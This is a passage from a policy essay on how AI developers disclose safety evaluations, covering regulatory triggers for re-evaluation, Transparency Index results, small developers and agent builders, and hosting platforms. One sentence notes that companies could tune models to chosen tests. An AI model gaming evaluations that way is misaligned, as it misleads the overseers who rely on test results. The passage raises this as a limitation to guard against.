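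The laws also do not say how big a change to a model must be to count as "substantial" or "material." Abraham and Bucknall suggest measurable triggers. A jump in a dangerous ability would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a safety filter or to the model's standing instructions would require a public log entry. They acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the chosen tests, and that changing the tests regularly could reduce this problem but not remove it.

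### Large labs

Large labs would probably still hold back some bad results even if publishing took no money or effort. They already run many of the tests, and $800 or even $80,000 is a small expense for a company that can train a frontier model. Evaluating a model is one of the cheaper parts of the alignment tax. Free testing software can't prevent the lost sales or lawsuits that may follow publication.

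The Transparency Index in effect tested whether companies report more when reporting is easier. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report instead of searching public documents themselves. Fourteen companies agreed and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. This suggests that a good form helps, but the researchers also published a ranking, which gave companies another reason to disclose. When they asked 23 companies in 2025, only seven submitted reports, and one of those that declined said its team was too busy. The form was still available, so companies' other reasons for taking part seem to have weakened.

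The clearest sign of weak incentives is that many labs skip steps that take almost no effort. Eight of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied don't identify the exact version of the model they tested. OpenAI already gives its models dated names, and its system card could include the tested version's name in a single line. Some companies may be following habit or the advice of cautious lawyers, but all of them are able to identify the version.

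Cloud platforms that sell many companies' models, such as Amazon's Bedrock, could refuse to list a model without a proper report. If the nine companies are typical, a rule that required safety figures would exclude two of them, and one that required the exact version would exclude eight. Nearly all of them could meet the second rule before a deadline by adding a line of text, much as most websites can change certificates before Chrome's deadline for P-256. The bigger obstacle is that the platforms earn money from the models and could lose customers to a platform that required less.

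### Small developers

Cost matters more to small companies. They can manage an $800 bill, but staff who can design a test and interpret the result are expensive. Someone from a non-profit told Reuel and colleagues that a lack of research staff held back its evaluations. Many small developers would probably publish more results if somebody else ran the tests.

But size doesn't determine how much a company discloses. AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than Google or Meta, raised its Transparency Index score from 25 in 2023 to 66, while Midjourney, another small company, scored 14. AI21 Labs sells to businesses that want documentation, whereas Midjourney generates images mostly for individuals, who rarely ask for risk reports.

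Many small companies build an agent on a larger company's model. They can't examine the model from the inside, and the model's maker doesn't know what the agent will do. Money alone doesn't solve this problem. Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze agents as an example. HubSpot builds them on OpenAI's models, and its customers decide what the agents may do and when they need approval. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the product, but published neither the methods nor the results. Publishing a summary would have taken little money or effort, so neither can explain why HubSpot didn't do it.

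Companies like this are mostly exempt from the laws' fullest duties, which apply to whoever trained the large model. Yet in the Agent Index, agents for businesses are missing the most safety information, 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. A rule covering these companies would have to require less than California requires of OpenAI, or it could push small companies out of the market.

Developers could start with a short form. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for models that anyone can download and change. The checklist covers whether the developer repeated the safety tests after changing the model, how many questions the test had, whether a person or another model graded the answers, and when. Numerical results are optional, so a volunteer could complete most of it without running a large test.

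Hosting companies could reduce the work further. A platform that already runs thousands of small developers' models could run standard tests on each one and publish the results on the model's page, much as web hosts switched on HTTPS for customers who had never thought about certificates. The platform would pay for the tests, and a developer with a bad score might move to a host that didn't publish scores.
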